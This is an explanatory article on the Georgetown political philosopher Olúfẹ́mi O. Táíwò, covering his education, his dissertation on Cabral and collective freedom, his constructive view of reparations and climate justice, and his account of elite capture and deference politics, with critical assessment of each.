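# Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò: his career, his philosophy of global justice and his criticism of effective altruism

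## Who is Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, and how did he become a philosopher of global justice?

Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò (born 1990) is an American political philosopher at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. He writes about colonialism, climate justice and how well-placed people take over institutions meant for others. He published two books in 2022: *Reconsidering Reparations*, on what the world owes for slavery and colonialism, and *Elite Capture*, on how the powerful took over identity politics. Readers interested in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and cost-effectiveness reasoning to decide how to do the most good, are most likely to encounter him through *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, a Guardian article he wrote with Joshua Stein, a postdoctoral fellow at Georgetown. It was published in November 2022, shortly after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. They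 argued that the movement had left itself open to capture by its rich donors.

Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò is easy to confuse with an older philosopher, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, who was born in Nigeria in 1956, teaches African political thought at Cornell University and wrote *Against Decolonisation*. Their names differ only by the middle initial, and their subjects overlap. Both have studied Amílcar Cabral, who led the fight against Portuguese rule in Guinea-Bissau and Cabo Verde, and they discussed him together in *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò and Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò on Cabral*, an episode of the podcast History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps. Everything below is about the Georgetown philosopher, Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò.

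### Education

Táíwò says his first philosophical questions came out of his family's migration. His parents moved from Nigeria to the United States in the 1980s, and he grew up in an affluent suburb in conservative southwestern Ohio. In *Interview with Olufemi Taiwo* (2018), he told David Reyes, a philosophy student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), about three things he knew growing up, any two of which made the third puzzling: there were stereotypes about Black people, people called Nigeria "underdeveloped", and the Nigerians he met had advanced degrees or skilled professions.

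He went to Indiana University to study economics and political science, expecting those subjects to explain why some places are poor. A macroeconomics textbook put him off. He told the climate magazine Grist in June 2022 that the book described a poor man in Bangladesh who drove a taxi, worked as a tailor and took other odd jobs. Táíwò expected the explanation for the man's poverty to have something to do with Bangladesh, but the book's explanation was that the man did not understand the principles of specialisation and trade.

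That answer has a real economic point behind it. People who concentrate on one trade usually get better at it and can exchange what they make for the other things they need. But a man may work four jobs because none of them brings steady business, or because he has no savings for a bad month, and then his poverty explains his lack of specialisation as much as the reverse. The textbook, as Táíwò remembered it, attributed the man's poverty to his own mistake and left out his country's history. He complained that the courses in general treated as background assumptions that he thought should be central, and philosophy seemed to be the place to question them. A semester as an intern at the federal Office of Management and Budget pushed him in a similar direction, because he met capable people working hard on programmes whose basic design somebody else had settled.

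He graduated from Indiana in 2012, with degrees in philosophy and political science according to Perry World House's *Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò*. After a year off, he began a doctorate at UCLA. The philosophy department there was largely analytic, favouring close argument about precisely stated questions, and offered little on race or empire. Táíwò took much of his coursework elsewhere, in history and cultural studies. His adviser, the political philosopher A.J. Julius, did teach on race and empire. Julius told Grist that supervising Táíwò meant "watching someone in permanent revolution". Daniela Dover, who sat on the dissertation committee, remembered that Táíwò expected to remain an outsider to professional philosophy and meant to use its institutions for his own purposes.

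### The dissertation

In his dissertation, *Autobiography*, Táíwò asks how *we* can be free. He sees the obstacles as the historical forces that separate people from each other, above all those that enlist some of us in keeping all of us unfree. Philosophers, he observes in the abstract, tend to approach freedom in the first person singular, asking how to protect me from other people and the natural world, which may get in the way of my powers. When they consider more people, they ask how you and I can both be free in the same place at the same time, which still treats each of us as a possible obstacle to the other.

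A colonial police force recruited from the colonised population shows the difference. Considered in the singular, each constable is simply someone who interferes with his neighbours. In the plural, he belongs to the same unfree "we" as they do, and the arrangement that set him against them needs explaining.

The first chapter is a study of "National Liberation and Culture", a speech Cabral gave in 1970. Cabral argued that foreign domination interrupts a people's own history and can last only by repressing their cultural life. Táíwò reads this as an account of a particular, historical kind of unfreedom. He claims that this account indicates what political freedom would look like from the standpoint of "we", and that it explains the unfreedom of whole peoples and of individuals in the same way.

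The second claim is more ambitious and easier to doubt. Cabral's party won independence for Guinea-Bissau and then governed it as the only legal party until 1991, so a people can recover its history, in Cabral's sense, while many of its members remain unfree. A defender of Táíwò could answer that such a state has kept the colonial system and only replaced the people running it. That may be right, but the defender would then have to explain who gets to act for the "we", a problem Táíwò returned to in *Elite Capture*.

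Chapter two is about conversation, which Táíwò treats as an intermediate case, larger than one person and smaller than a nation or a race. Philosophers of language often describe the speakers in a conversation as building up a stock of information that they treat as shared. When someone asserts something and nobody objects, everyone goes on speaking and acting as though it were true. Táíwò adds that speakers in different social positions do not use this public information on equal terms. Suppose a colonial official tells a group of farmers that the land they work is unoccupied. The farmers know better, but they may have to talk as if he were right in every later dealing with him.

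In the third chapter he returns to Cabral's speech and asks what it is for an individual to be unfree in a colonial society. Moral philosophers usually begin from a rational agent who weighs reasons and acts on them. Táíwò gives reasons to rework that concept and other basic ones. He told Reyes that everybody can see that a prisoner or a despot's subject is unfree, but that he thought unfreedom was often sneakier than that. He wanted to know how the wrong social norms or the wrong public information could also make a person unfree.

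### Cabral and other influences

Cabral is the thinker Táíwò admires most. He is also the best introduction to what Táíwò and others call the Black radical tradition, the body of thought and activism that opposes racism, colonialism and capitalism together. Cabral founded and led the independence party of Guinea-Bissau and Cabo Verde. Firoze Manji describes him as a poet, military strategist and prolific writer on revolution and culture, and credits the wars he led with helping to bring down Portugal's African empire. Like others in the tradition, Cabral developed his theory while organising.

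Cabral was a Marxist, but Epoché Magazine (2022) argues that in the 1970 speech he was careful not to assume that any one factor, even economic production, always explains a people's situation. El Nabolsy argues in *Amílcar Cabral's modernist philosophy of culture and cultural liberation* (2020) that Cabral saw culture as historical and without a fixed essence. Cultural liberation therefore meant autonomy, a people's power to direct its own culture, and Cabral did not equate it with preserving old ways. Scholars still differ over what was central to his thought. Carreira da Silva and Vieira argue in *Amílcar Cabral, Colonial Soil and the Politics of Insubmission* (2024) that it was "insubmission", an idea they trace to his early research as an agronomist. The emphasis on autonomy is closest to the work of Táíwò, who measures justice by what people are in a position to do and decide.

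Táíwò also drew on the philosophy of language, though he told Reyes that in his second year at UCLA he would have yelled at anyone who predicted he would study semantics. He changed his mind because three groups of philosophers seemed to be working on parts of one problem. Feminist philosophers and philosophers of race were asking how unfreedom shows up in particular conversations, such as those between men and women. Philosophers of language had theories of what an assertion is and how hearers respond to it, and epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, asked what response would be rational. He wanted to join these to an account of political structure. His early paper "The Empire Has No Clothes" (2018) is part of this work, and it already shows his impatience with colleagues who look for ever subtler forms of power. In his view, the power that matters most is usually plainly visible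 in institutions, and the neglected questions are how those institutions arose and what could replace them.

Táíwò mainly took a method from German transcendental philosophy, which began with Immanuel Kant. Kant asked what must already be in place for something, such as knowledge or free action, to be possible. Táíwò formed many of his ideas in argument with Kant and Kant's successor Johann Gottlieb Fichte, and he values both for being systematic. He thinks a philosopher who sets out a complete picture becomes answerable for whether its parts fit together.

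Accountability is also part of his idea of what philosophy is for. He told Reyes that if someone wants you to believe or do something, they owe you a reason, and that this fundamental mutual accountability makes being a philosopher a way of living "constitutively opposed to domination". When Reyes asked about teaching in prisons, he answered that the education system trains some people to comply and others to write the rules, so philosophers should look for students whom nobody has invited to question the rules. His view of philosophy as opposed to domination is better taken as an ideal than as a description of the discipline's history, because many philosophers have argued for domination, as Táíwò himself points out about Plato's *Republic*.

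### Posts and affiliations

Georgetown University hired Táíwò before he had finished his dissertation. Its philosophy department announced in *Promotions & Hiring*, on 9 March 2018, that he would join as an assistant professor that autumn. The department's current list, *Faculty & Instructors*, has him as an associate professor with interests in social and political philosophy and in meta-ethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Another Georgetown page, the biography *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, lists him as an assistant professor in the text but an associate professor in the appointment field. He was probably promoted in the second half of 2022, since Grist called him an assistant professor that June and Democracy Now!, an American news programme, had introduced him as an associate professor by January 2023.

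In the 2021–22 academic year he was also a visiting scholar at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, where he worked on climate and sustainability. He is a fellow of the Climate and Community Institute, a policy research group that lists him as a contributor to reports on publicly owned renewable energy and on debt relief as a form of climate reparations. According to Haymarket Books, the publisher of *Elite Capture*, he has also held a Freedom Scholar fellowship from the Marguerite Casey Foundation and is on the editorial team of the magazine *Hammer & Hope*.

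### Public writing

Táíwò began writing for general readers early, with articles in Slate and Pacific Standard on climate justice and colonialism. He has since written for The Guardian, The New Yorker, Foreign Policy, Boston Review, Dissent and Al Jazeera. Between December 2021 and January 2022, he wrote several short essays for The Nation on who really runs the world. Judging by The Nation's list of his articles, the candidates included royal families, the United Fruit Company in Guatemala, bankers, gangsters, management consultants and corporations such as Amazon. He has also written for Hammer & Hope on subjects including direct democracy and the climate movement.

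A May 2020 essay in Boston Review, which Táíwò later expanded into *Elite Capture*, did much to bring him readers outside philosophy. *Whatever Happened to Identity Politics?*, a column that Perry World House reposted, names him as a particular influence on a year of doubts about whether talk of social justice serves the oppressed. In June 2022 he appeared on the podcast of the television host Chris Hayes (Perry World House, 2022). By then he had 48,000 Twitter followers, and Grist ranked him among the country's most publicly prominent philosophers. The attention continued after 2022, the year his two books came out. The Drift, a literary magazine that interviewed him that year, interviewed him again in 2025.

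Táíwò's 2025 essay for The Nation, *Examined Lives*, shows how much this writing still draws on his dissertation. It reviews *Open Socrates*, a book in which Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, urges readers to live as Socrates did. Callard argues that most of us live fifteen minutes at a time, doing whatever seems right in one situation and contradicting it in the next, which she calls "wavering". Her cure is a conversation in which one person proposes an answer and the other tries to refute it. Together they can pursue truth and avoid error, two aims that conflict when one person attempts both alone.

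Táíwò agrees with much of this. He wants more people to live philosophically, and he calls Callard's discussion of wavering a real contribution. But he objects that she describes the examined life in terms of conversational roles and neglects the social roles that decide who gets to converse. She places equality and respect in an "inner world" of conversation, above everyday cares. Táíwò replies that nobody can enter that world hungry or exhausted, or without partners who will treat them with respect. Callard reads the quarrel between Agamemnon and Achilles in the *Iliad*, for example, as a contest over whether each will acknowledge the other as an equal. Táíwò notes that both men could take part in the discussion because they were nobles, while the women they were quarrelling over had no part in it. Socrates, too, could draw on his status as a free man and the intellectual life of Athens.

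The argument is Kantian in form, though Táíwò does not mention Kant. He starts with something valuable, open-ended conversation, and asks what has to be in place before anyone can have it. This is a strong objection to the claim that equality properly belongs in conversation. It is a weaker objection to the advice to examine one's life, which Táíwò does not reject, because a person with enough food and leisure can follow that advice whatever the causes of their good fortune.

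Táíwò's argument is less certain when he claims Socrates's support. Socrates accepted execution when he could have gone into exile, and Táíwò takes this as loyalty to his city rather than duty to reason or to institutions. But in Plato's *Crito*, the dialogue about that decision, Socrates says that he follows whichever argument seems best to him on reflection, and he stays because he cannot refute the argument for staying. His bond with Athens is a premise in that argument, so the episode gives some support to both Táíwò and Callard. Táíwò's case from the *Republic* is stronger. Its characters debate how a society should distribute property, power and education, and which arrangements would allow anyone to philosophise, so Plato himself set a precedent for using Socratic conversation to examine the social order.

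## What does he argue about reparations and climate change?

Táíwò's first book, *Reconsidering Reparations* (Oxford University Press, 2022), argues that slavery and colonialism built the world system we live in. That system still sends advantages to some people and places and disadvantages to others, and both accumulate. In his view, reparations should therefore remake the system, and they will not last if they ignore climate change, which will do most harm where disadvantage has already built up. His later objection to Callard, that she overlooks how people came to have unequal places in a conversation, makes a similar point on a smaller scale.

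### Global racial empire

Táíwò calls the system "global racial empire". In a summary of the book for the LPE Project, a blog on law and political economy, he traces it to the fifteenth century, when a handful of European empires began to join the continents into one political and economic order. They seized land, destroyed Indigenous peoples and shipped enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. That order gave rise to the Industrial Revolution, global capitalism and the energy system that is now warming the planet.

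He argues that the empires of this period set up the state system and the industries that still largely explain who gets what. He does not claim that their crimes were morally unique. When the philosopher Lily Hu asked him in a 2022 interview what set these crimes apart from older injustices such as the campaigns of Genghis Khan, he answered that atrocities are very old and white people did not invent them.

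In the book he compares the system to a network of aqueducts that carries advantages and disadvantages instead of water. The channels keep carrying them long after the builders have died. Money accumulates where the channels end, but so do universities, competent governments and toxic waste. A few decades of formal independence is little time to reverse this. Táíwò told the podcast host Christiane Wisehart, in *Reconsidering Reparations with Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, that his father is older than the country of Nigeria.

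According to Grist, figures in the book's appendix show that most former colonial powers have average incomes well over twice those of many of their former colonies, with similar patterns in life expectancy, maternal mortality and literacy. These figures fit Táíwò's account but do not prove it, because they do not separate the effects of colonial rule from earlier or later differences. The histories of particular countries are better evidence. After Haiti won its independence, for example, France made it pay an indemnity and other governments refused to recognise it. Citibank later profited from American interference there. Haiti's poverty would be hard to explain without these events.

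### The quarrel with Rawls

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) still dominates English-language political philosophy. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, Black or white. Nobody could then rig the rules in their favour, so he reasoned that the principles they agreed on would be just.

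Táíwò objects that this makes justice a matter for single states. A Pacific island nation could adopt perfectly fair laws and still disappear under the sea because of emissions from countries that industrialised early. Rawls did address international justice later, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), but he attributed a country's wealth mainly to its own political culture, which is close to the opposite of Táíwò's view.

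He also accuses Rawls of a "snapshot view", which judges a distribution at one moment and ignores how it came about and what it will lead to. For example, a new coal plant in India provides cheap electricity for air conditioning in increasingly severe heat, so it may look fair to the people alive now, but its emissions will harm their grandchildren. The snapshot view also ignores that Britain and other countries grew rich on coal, which is a reason for them to help pay for a cleaner alternative.

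This reading of Rawls is only partly right. In her review of *Reconsidering Reparations* for the journal *Mind*, Megan Blomfield (2022) calls it "a bit misleading", because Rawls thought that nobody could judge a distribution without knowing whether just institutions had produced it. Rawls also required each generation to save enough for the next one to keep its institutions just, which partly answers the coal example. Blomfield agrees, however, that he paid too little attention to the history that produced the global distribution. Táíwò told Hu that while Rawls was writing about an ideal society, Cabral was fighting the Portuguese empire.

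On this question Táíwò places himself nearer to Robert Nozick, the libertarian who held that a distribution is just if people acquired and exchanged their holdings justly. People usually use Nozick's principle to defend private property, but Táíwò applies its concern with history to real countries, such as the United States and Haiti. He told Hu that American influence over Haitian minimum wages partly explains Haitian poverty, and that a few donations through GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, would not change that influence.

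He is also wary of basing the case for reparations on history alone. A rich country may take on climate costs to atone for its ancestors' wrongs and feel absolved, even if the money goes out as loans or protects asset managers' investments. He therefore wants to judge reparations by what they build.

### The constructive view

On Táíwò's "constructive view", reparations are the project of building a just world, with the burdens shared out in light of past injustice. He calls this "worldmaking", a term he takes from the political theorist Adom Getachew, who used it to describe the anticolonial leaders of the mid-twentieth century. These leaders wanted more than independence for their own countries. In the 1970s they demanded a New International Economic Order, with fairer rules for trade between former colonies and rich states.

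Táíwò's goal is a world in which everyone has the capabilities, or real opportunities to do and be things, that they need to live as equals. These include economic power and political agency as well as the means of survival. He talks about building this world in a literal sense, and told Benjamin R. Cohen in *An Interview with Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò* that there need to be more actual trees with roots in the actual ground.

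He contrasts his view with two others. Supporters of "harm repair" want to make people better off by as much as past injustice made them worse off. Supporters of "relationship repair" want to use apologies or truth commissions to restore good moral and political relations, for instance between African Americans and the federal government.

Georgetown, his own university, shows the difference. According to *What form should slavery and colonialism reparations take?* (African Business, 2025), its Jesuit founders financed it with plantations worked by enslaved people. Some early students' parents paid tuition by leasing enslaved people's labour to the university. In 1838 the Jesuits sold 272 people to save the university from insolvency.

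A supporter of harm repair would ask how much worse off the descendants of those 272 people are and try to make up the difference. But these descendants would not have been better off without slavery. They would never have existed, because different people would have met and had children. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Táíwò takes it as a reason to reject the harm approach. A supporter of relationship repair can avoid the calculation by asking for an apology, which Georgetown has made, and for a better relationship with the descendants. But an apology doesn't change the university's wealth or purposes.

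In a 2022 interview, *The Constructive View of Reparations and Philosophical Frameworks of Global Justice*, Táíwò described the reparations he would want from Georgetown. The sale of 272 enslaved people denied them any say over their own lives, so he argued that their descendants should help decide what form reparations take. He also said the university should change its purpose and serve public needs for knowledge more than private ones.

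He includes himself in this history. The sale is part of why Georgetown still exists, and so part of why he, a Black philosopher, has a salary and the prestige that helped him get the book contract. This makes it hard to place him in a simple division between people who owe reparations and people who have a claim to them.

His main complaint about both rival views is that they leave in place the system that caused the harm. In *How to Repair the Planet*, an interview for Dissent, the historian William P. Jones asked him about choosing between reparations and universal programmes. Táíwò borrowed an example from the scholar Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor. If a government gives everyone health insurance but does not change how it trains doctors and nurses, Black mothers will still get worse care. So even a universal programme may need redesigning around the people the old system treated worst.

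Blomfield remarks in passing that twenty pages on the rival theories are too few to convince their defenders, though she notes that Táíwò did not intend his criticisms to be decisive. Part of his answer is that he never set out to settle the academic debate. He told Hu that philosophers can contribute to a topic with a long history of political struggle without acting as though they own it. That is a fair account of his priorities, but it is not a reply to a defender of harm repair who thinks a rough estimate of the damage would be enough.

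Táíwò admits that the constructive view has a drawback. A cash transfer clearly separates those who pay from those who receive. In a rebuilt world the difference between one resident and another is much less stark, and he accepts that many people want reparations to mark that difference. In an interview reposted as Portside's *Reparations as a Construction Project*, he spoke of "genuine tradeoffs" and doubted that reparations which durably change the world could also assign people strict roles by their current racial identity. But he told Jones that he supports cash payments to African Americans descended from people enslaved in the United States, and he expects these payments to stand a better chance if other demands for reparations are part of a global conversation.

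### Who should pay

Blomfield's more serious doubt is whether the word "reparations" adds anything. Blomfield argues that we ought to build a just world whatever happened in the past, and that the world before European expansion was also unjust, so it is unclear why the whole task should be called a repair for slavery and colonialism. Táíwò answers that history determines how the cost should be shared. The largest shares should fall on those who gained most: multinational companies, the countries of the Global North, and racially advantaged households with high incomes.

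Táíwò borrows the legal idea of strict liability, under which someone may have to pay for damage without being at fault, and avoids the language of guilt. The analogy is imperfect because strict liability normally falls on whoever caused the damage, and a family that inherited its advantages caused none. His position is closer to the beneficiary-pays principle in climate ethics, which holds that those who gain from an injustice should help to put it right even if they are blameless.

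Either way, someone has to measure the gain. Blomfield lists Singapore, Ireland, Qatar, Bermuda, Finland and South Korea, all fairly rich, and asks how much of their advantage comes from global racial empire and how much they achieved in spite of it. Táíwò told Wisehart that working out exactly how much Citibank profited from Haiti would mean untangling two centuries of other people's wrongs. He would instead ask what it would take for Haitians to govern themselves and meet their needs, and what share of that project Citibank should fund.

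This is a better question for planning, but the difficulty remains. Setting Citibank's share still requires either estimating its historical gains or charging it according to its present wealth. Charging by wealth is practical and would often make the same places pay. But a rich country that never had colonies would then pay as much as an equally rich former empire. Payment would no longer depend on history, which was Táíwò's reason for calling the project reparations.

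Blomfield suggests that for some purposes it may be simpler to treat reparations as a debt between lasting institutions. France, for example, existed when it wronged Haiti and still exists. This approach would also fit the demands that the Caribbean Community's reparations commission, one of Táíwò's inspirations, makes of particular European governments, starting with an apology. Táíwò thinks the debt approach divides the world too neatly into debtors and creditors. Blomfield replies that it need not, since a person can belong to several groups, some with debts and others with claims. Her case seems stronger here, at least for claims against states.

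### Why climate change comes in

Táíwò told Jones that he was surprised to end up writing about the climate. He got there by treating reparations as a practical project, like building a house, which starts with checking whether the ground will hold it. A world three degrees hotter, with mass displacement and frightened elites, would be poor ground for racial justice. A government may pay for good schools in a coastal city and then lose them to the next hurricane or the political backlash that follows.

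Táíwò thinks that a politics of climate emergency without justice would most likely help the far right, because it would treat the least powerful people as acceptable losses. He gives this answer to those who say the emergency leaves no time for arguments about race. He also argues that oil-producing countries have little reason to join a green transition led by the countries that gained most from fossil fuels, unless those countries offer them something. By his figures, South Sudan, Nigeria and Angola get more than 40 per cent of their government revenue from oil and gas.

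This is also the best reply to the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni, who asks in *What Will Worldmaking Require?* what happens if communities that decide their own future, as Táíwò wants, decide to burn coal. India is building coal plants partly to meet demand for air conditioning, and many people in poorer countries suspect that Western calls for restraint are a new form of colonialism. Money and technology from rich countries would make the clean choice easier but would not guarantee it. Táíwò sometimes describes reparations and climate justice as the same project. His argument supports the more modest claim that reparations are unlikely to last without climate action, and that climate action will be fairer, and perhaps easier to agree on, with reparations.

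### From cash transfers to geoengineering

The book's proposals include unconditional cash transfers, more climate funding from rich countries, an end to tax havens, community control of resources, and moving money out of fossil fuels and into Black and Indigenous communities. Battistoni finds them too modest for someone who wants to remake the world. Most would help people cope with a hotter climate, and few would directly cut emissions. She asks why Táíwò does not aim to reorganise the world economy, as the supporters of the New International Economic Order did.

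In April 2022 Táíwò and Patrick Bigger, in *Debt Justice for Climate Reparations*, a report for the Climate and Community Project, described a "doom loop" in which lenders charge higher interest to countries that face storms and drought. Those countries then have less to spend on protection, so the next disaster does more damage and they have to borrow again. Táíwò and Bigger call on the United States and other rich countries to cancel the debts they hold and restructure the rest. They found that 19 of the 20 most climate-vulnerable countries owed their debts mostly or entirely to official creditors, such as governments and public lenders, and concluded that relief was feasible. But the United States cannot cancel other lenders' loans, so relief on that scale would take agreement among many governments and institutions.

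Private creditors have often refused to join debt relief schemes, so Táíwò and Bigger want regulators to pressure them, for instance by making banks hold larger reserves against distressed debt. They also call for some of the damages courts award against fossil fuel companies to go to vulnerable countries as grants. When the report came out, rich governments were still falling short of the $100 billion a year they had promised in climate finance. They had also counted private investment and loans towards that target, although loans add to the debts of the countries they are meant to help.

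These proposals would shift power over money, which answers part of Battistoni's complaint. They would do less to change the terms on which poorer countries sell raw materials, an example she gives. On emissions, the sociologist Daniel Aldana Cohen notes in *Reconsidering the Future* that Táíwò has advocated nationalising fossil fuel companies.

Táíwò disagrees with parts of the left about carbon removal, the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by machines, forests or soils. Many climate activists distrust it because oil companies can use the promise of it to keep polluting. With three other academics, he proposed a publicly owned, democratically controlled carbon removal authority for the United States, similar to a municipal water service. An article in The New Republic makes the case for such a model. Even after a full switch to renewable energy, some emissions would remain, mainly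 from farming, and limiting warming to about 1.5 degrees might require removing 1.5 to 3.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Removing one billion tonnes by industrial means would take about a tenth of the world's electricity. Public ownership would address the profit motive, but it would not make removal on that scale cheaper or easier.

Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, is even more controversial. Some critics want to abandon research on it because they think it perpetuates colonialism. Táíwò and Shuchi Talati (2022), in *Who Are the Engineers?*, reply that this argument is itself "performatively colonial", and they recommend more inclusive governance of the research.

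The risks are serious. The Caravan's *Africa Is Not a Solar Geoengineering Test Site* warns of changed rainfall and disrupted monsoons, and recalls the history of harmful experiments on Black people. In *SRM Research in Africa Is Not Neo-Colonial Experimentation*, the African scientists Nana Ama Browne Klutse and Babatunde Abiodun reply that calls to halt research diminish the work Africans already do in the field. Their reply supports Táíwò against the claim that banning research would be the anticolonial choice. But it does not settle who would control the technology if the research succeeded, and a powerful country could use the results regardless of what African scientists advised.

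### The perspective of the ancestor

No one alive will see global racial empire fully replaced. In the last chapter, Táíwò suggests that people can bear this by thinking of themselves as ancestors. He draws on his Yoruba heritage, but his plainest example is a man who practises a Japanese-style craft, making soy sauce in wooden barrels. The man can do this because his grandfather and a neighbour planted the trees about a century ago. They could not predict the twenty-first century, but they trusted that somebody would be there to use the wood.

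The book's political example is the Malê revolt of 1835, in which enslaved and freed people rose up in Salvador, Brazil. The authorities defeated them, and Brazil did not abolish slavery until 1888. Táíwò told Political Research Associates in *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022) that revolts like this one wore down the will to keep the system going. Cohen considers this way of placing oneself in history the book's main contribution to climate politics, more than any of its policies. When the poet Claire Schwartz asked Táíwò in *Assuming the Perspective of the Ancestor* (2022) whether it was a kind of hope, he accepted the word but offered "resolve" as an alternative.

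The comparison with abolition has a weakness. Abolition in 1888 came much too late for millions of people, but it did end legal slavery for everyone after them. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a climate victory in fifty years would still leave later generations with the damage caused by the delay. The journalist Wen Stephenson raised a version of this objection with Táíwò in *Thinking Like an Ancestor on a Burning Planet* (2025), an interview for The Nation, asking what happens if it is too late to be good ancestors.

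Táíwò agreed that it had. People are already dying from warming that governments failed to prevent, and he said we have failed those who are children now. But each half a degree of warming avoided still makes the world better than it would otherwise be, so past failure does not change what to do next. This is a convincing reason to keep going, but it also makes the ancestor's patience much less comforting than in the story of the barrels.

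Stephenson spoke to him in January and April 2025, at the start of the second Trump administration. Táíwò described the move towards a repressive police state as "their plan for climate change", in which a few people would have security, some of them in private bunkers, and everyone else would be abandoned. He said that the struggle for racial justice could not be separated from the defence of public services and democratic institutions. This generation's task, he suggested, might simply be to keep those institutions from failing so that the next generation could use them to achieve more. He thought this would take a mass movement, not just careful policy work by a few lawmakers' aides, and he pointed to rank-and-file organising in the United Auto Workers as a sign that such a movement was possible.

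The argument follows from the constructive view, since a government that dismantles climate policy makes a just world harder to build. It also raises Blomfield's worry about redundancy again, because many people want to protect elections and public services without thinking about slavery or colonialism. Táíwò needs those people in the movement. He told Jones in 2022 that much of the programme could go ahead without the word "reparations".

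## What does he mean by elite capture?

For Táíwò, elite capture happens when a small, well-placed group takes resources or institutions that could benefit many people and uses them for its own narrower ends. The term comes from research on development aid, and his second book, *Elite Capture*, applies it to attention, ideas and political movements.

### From village aid to political ideas

In development research, elite capture usually means that aid meant for everyone ends up with the people who were already doing best. For example, a donor sends money for a village's poorest households and relies on local people to hand it out, but the influential ones keep much of it. Daftary (2010), in *Investigating the 'Elite Capture' Hypothesis*, blames elite capture for persistent poverty in places that receive help. The elites are often local. *Understanding Elite Capture*, a brief from the Pakistan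 Institute of Development Economics, counts large landowners, village heads, caste leaders and people with political connections among them.

Táíwò follows the political scientist Jo Freeman, who defined an elite as a small group with power over a larger group to which it belongs, usually without being directly responsible to it. Whether someone belongs to an elite therefore depends on which group is being considered. A village head can be part of the elite in his village but not in the capital.

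In his Boston Review essay *Identity Politics and Elite Capture* (2020), Táíwò extended the idea from money to knowledge, attention and values. His main historical example comes from *Black Bourgeoisie* (1957), a study of the Black middle class by the sociologist E. Franklin Frazier. In 1900 Booker T. Washington founded the National Negro Business League to promote a separate Black economy as a way out of white domination. The 115 people at its first meeting were together worth less than $1 million. More than half a century later, the country's eleven Black-owned banks together held less capital than the average local bank in a smaller white city.

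The plan could not work, but Frazier argued that it survived because it suited business owners who wanted Black customers to themselves and professionals who hoped to sell their knowledge of those customers to white marketing firms. These people captured an agenda, turning a hope for freedom into a campaign to shop at certain businesses. Táíwò thinks Frazier overstated his case when he wrote that the Black middle class exploited the Black masses as ruthlessly as white people did.

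Táíwò uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value capture" to explain how a whole group's values can shift. People start with rich and subtle values, encounter a simplified version of them, and gradually adopt it. For example, someone who wants to be healthy buys a step counter and ends up caring about steps. Táíwò adds that elites have the most influence over which simplified version everyone encounters, much as a game's designers decide what scores points.

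He takes an example from Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor. The Congressional Black Caucus co-sponsored the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986, which set mandatory minimum sentences and added $1.7 billion to the drug war while welfare programmes lost money. The law let the caucus appear to be acting on crack cocaine, but working-class Black people still faced the epidemic, along with harsher policing.

This example also shows that elite capture is harder to identify outside village aid programs. A researcher studying aid can compare the households that qualified for it with those that received it. Nobody has a similar list of what Black Americans wanted in 1986, and many working-class residents, frightened by crack, also asked for tougher policing. It is therefore hard to tell whether the caucus captured their agenda or made the same mistake they did.

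### Why it needs no conspiracy

Táíwò describes elite capture as "systems behavior". In a May 2022 interview, The Nation's *When Did the Ruling Class Get Woke?*, he said that it gets worse when the gap between elites and everyone else widens, or when the institutions that could restrain elites lose power. He does not think a secret committee directs it, and joked in The Drift's *Justice at the Necessary Scale* that the ruling class is "more like the NBA than it is a council of people". He told Portside that the world system is too large and unpredictable for anyone to have designed it, although European empires came disturbingly close to planning the world at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed how to exploit Africa.

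Elite capture in Táíwò's sense differs from corruption, although development researchers have used the two terms in similar ways. Suppose a city plans its bus routes at public meetings on weekday afternoons. Retired homeowners attend while cleaners are at work, so the new routes suit the homeowners, even though nobody has paid a bribe or broken a rule.

Elite capture doesn't require hypocrisy, since the homeowners may sincerely believe they speak for the whole city. Holding the meetings in the evening might change much more than replacing them with nicer homeowners would. Táíwò accepts that greed and dishonesty exist, but he thinks blaming elite capture entirely on the morals of elites confuses an effect with a cause. He is more interested in why a handful of diversity consultants have so much influence over how millions of people talk about identity.

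Táíwò says that almost everything in social life tends towards elite capture, but his account also implies that some groups should suffer from it more than others. For example, a union whose members can vote out its leaders should do better than one whose leaders choose their successors. Researchers could test this claim, though Táíwò supports it with historical cases rather than systematic comparisons.

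### The argument against deference

Táíwò's other 2020 essay, *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, appeared in the magazine The Philosopher. It begins with a phone call with Helen, a freelance journalist who had abandoned a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black. She offered Táíwò the story and her notes, but it was about a kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood that he had never lived in either.

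Helen was acting on a popular version of standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they know, that marginalised people have some advantages in gaining certain kinds of knowledge, and that research should take both into account. Táíwò accepts all of this, but he objects to what he calls deference politics, which means giving attention and authority to whoever in the room seems to represent a marginalised group. Jacobin's *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022), whose title comes from a line in the essay, describes his complaint as a defence of the original idea, which came out of Marxism and the women's liberation movement.

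Táíwò's argument starts with who gets into newsrooms, seminars and boardrooms. The people there have already got through schools, job interviews and border controls. The people worst affected by injustice are more likely to be in prison, short of work or among the 44 per cent of the world's population who, by his figure, had no internet access. Táíwò uses himself as an example. After 1965, American immigration law favoured skilled workers, which helped his parents to enter the country. Their income and education then helped him get into advanced classes and university. The law's preference for skilled workers also largely explains why the Nigerians he met in Ohio had so many degrees, which had puzzled him as a child.

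The advantages that get people into the room also make them different from the people outside it. A Black professor may know a lot about being the only Black person in a meeting but very little about eviction. He may care most about tenure and whose work gets cited, while the cleaners at his conference care about their wages. This can happen even if he isn't selfish, because everyone knows their own problems best.

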